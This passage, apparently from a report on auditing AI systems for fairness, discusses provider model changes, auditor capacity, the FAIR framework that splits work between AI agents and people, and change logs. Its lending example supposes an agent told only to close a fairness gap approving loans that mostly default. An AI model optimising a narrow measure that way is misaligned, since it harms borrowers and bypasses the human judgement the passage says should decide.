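Recording and announcing changes would solve much of the problem, but today's contracts don't require providers to do it. Facchini suggests that a law could require a new audit after a retirement notice, or that contracts could guarantee notice and stability. A law would help small customers more, because they have little power to negotiate with a large provider.

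Even a complete version record might not show a change in a model's behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew within five weeks, perhaps by chance, while the model name in its responses stayed the same. Auditing only when the recorded name changed would have missed this, so an organisation would also need to repeat a small fairness test regularly.

Model changes may also strain the supply of auditors. Annual audits can be spread over the year, but when a provider retires a popular model, every customer still using it needs a new audit at about the same time. Customers that had kept their old test could run it on the replacement model themselves and bring in an outside auditor only if the results differed.

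### Dividing the work between people and software

Rai, Tian and Xue published an ambitious answer to the problem of cost in September 2026. They hold that no one-off fix can resolve the conflicts between different ideas of fairness. Under their design, FAIR, an organisation repeatedly finds these conflicts and resolves them for the time being.

AI agents handle routine monitoring and refinement of the system, while people set its aims, settle trade-offs and supervise. Repairs can involve the data, the model or the decision rule, the three places where a fairness intervention can act. The organisation sorts its systems by risk, so that people have more control over the riskiest and the rest can run with more autonomy. The people affected give structured feedback so that monitoring and repairs can reflect changes in their views of fairness.

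The earlier lending examples show where the software's job would end. After 100 people in group B fell from the middle score to the lowest, the share of the group's would-be repayers who got a loan dropped from 80% to about 74%. An agent could detect this if it had estimates of how rejected applicants would have repaid. It could also calculate that restoring the 80% would mean approving 120 people with the lowest score, 84 of whom would default.

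People should decide whether to do this. It would restore equal opportunity, but most of the extra borrowers would end up with a worse credit score. The lender might prefer to accept a temporary gap, offer smaller loans or look for better evidence about who in that band would repay. An agent instructed only to keep the gap near zero would approve the loans.

This division of labour makes frequent checks cheaper but makes choosing the right aim more important. An agent that repairs a system to meet a bad measure will produce a bad result sooner than a yearly audit using the same measure would. If agents keep adjusting the model, a rule that requires a new assessment after every substantial modification becomes hard to apply, because someone has to decide when a series of small repairs adds up to a substantial one.

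FAIR also assumes that the organisation monitoring a system can change it, which *Auditing a Moving Target* criticises. A company that rents its model can adjust its own data, prompts and decision rules, but it can't refine the model's weights or stop the provider from replacing them. Its monitoring therefore has to begin with the provider's changes.

Rai, Tian and Xue call for a log of every change to the data, model or decision policy that affects fairness. Such a log would also help outside auditors, who could start with what changed since their last visit instead of examining the whole system again. It would show who changed a cut-off, when and why, which a series of passing scores doesn't show. The log wouldn't record changes in the population, so auditors would still need recent decisions and outcomes.
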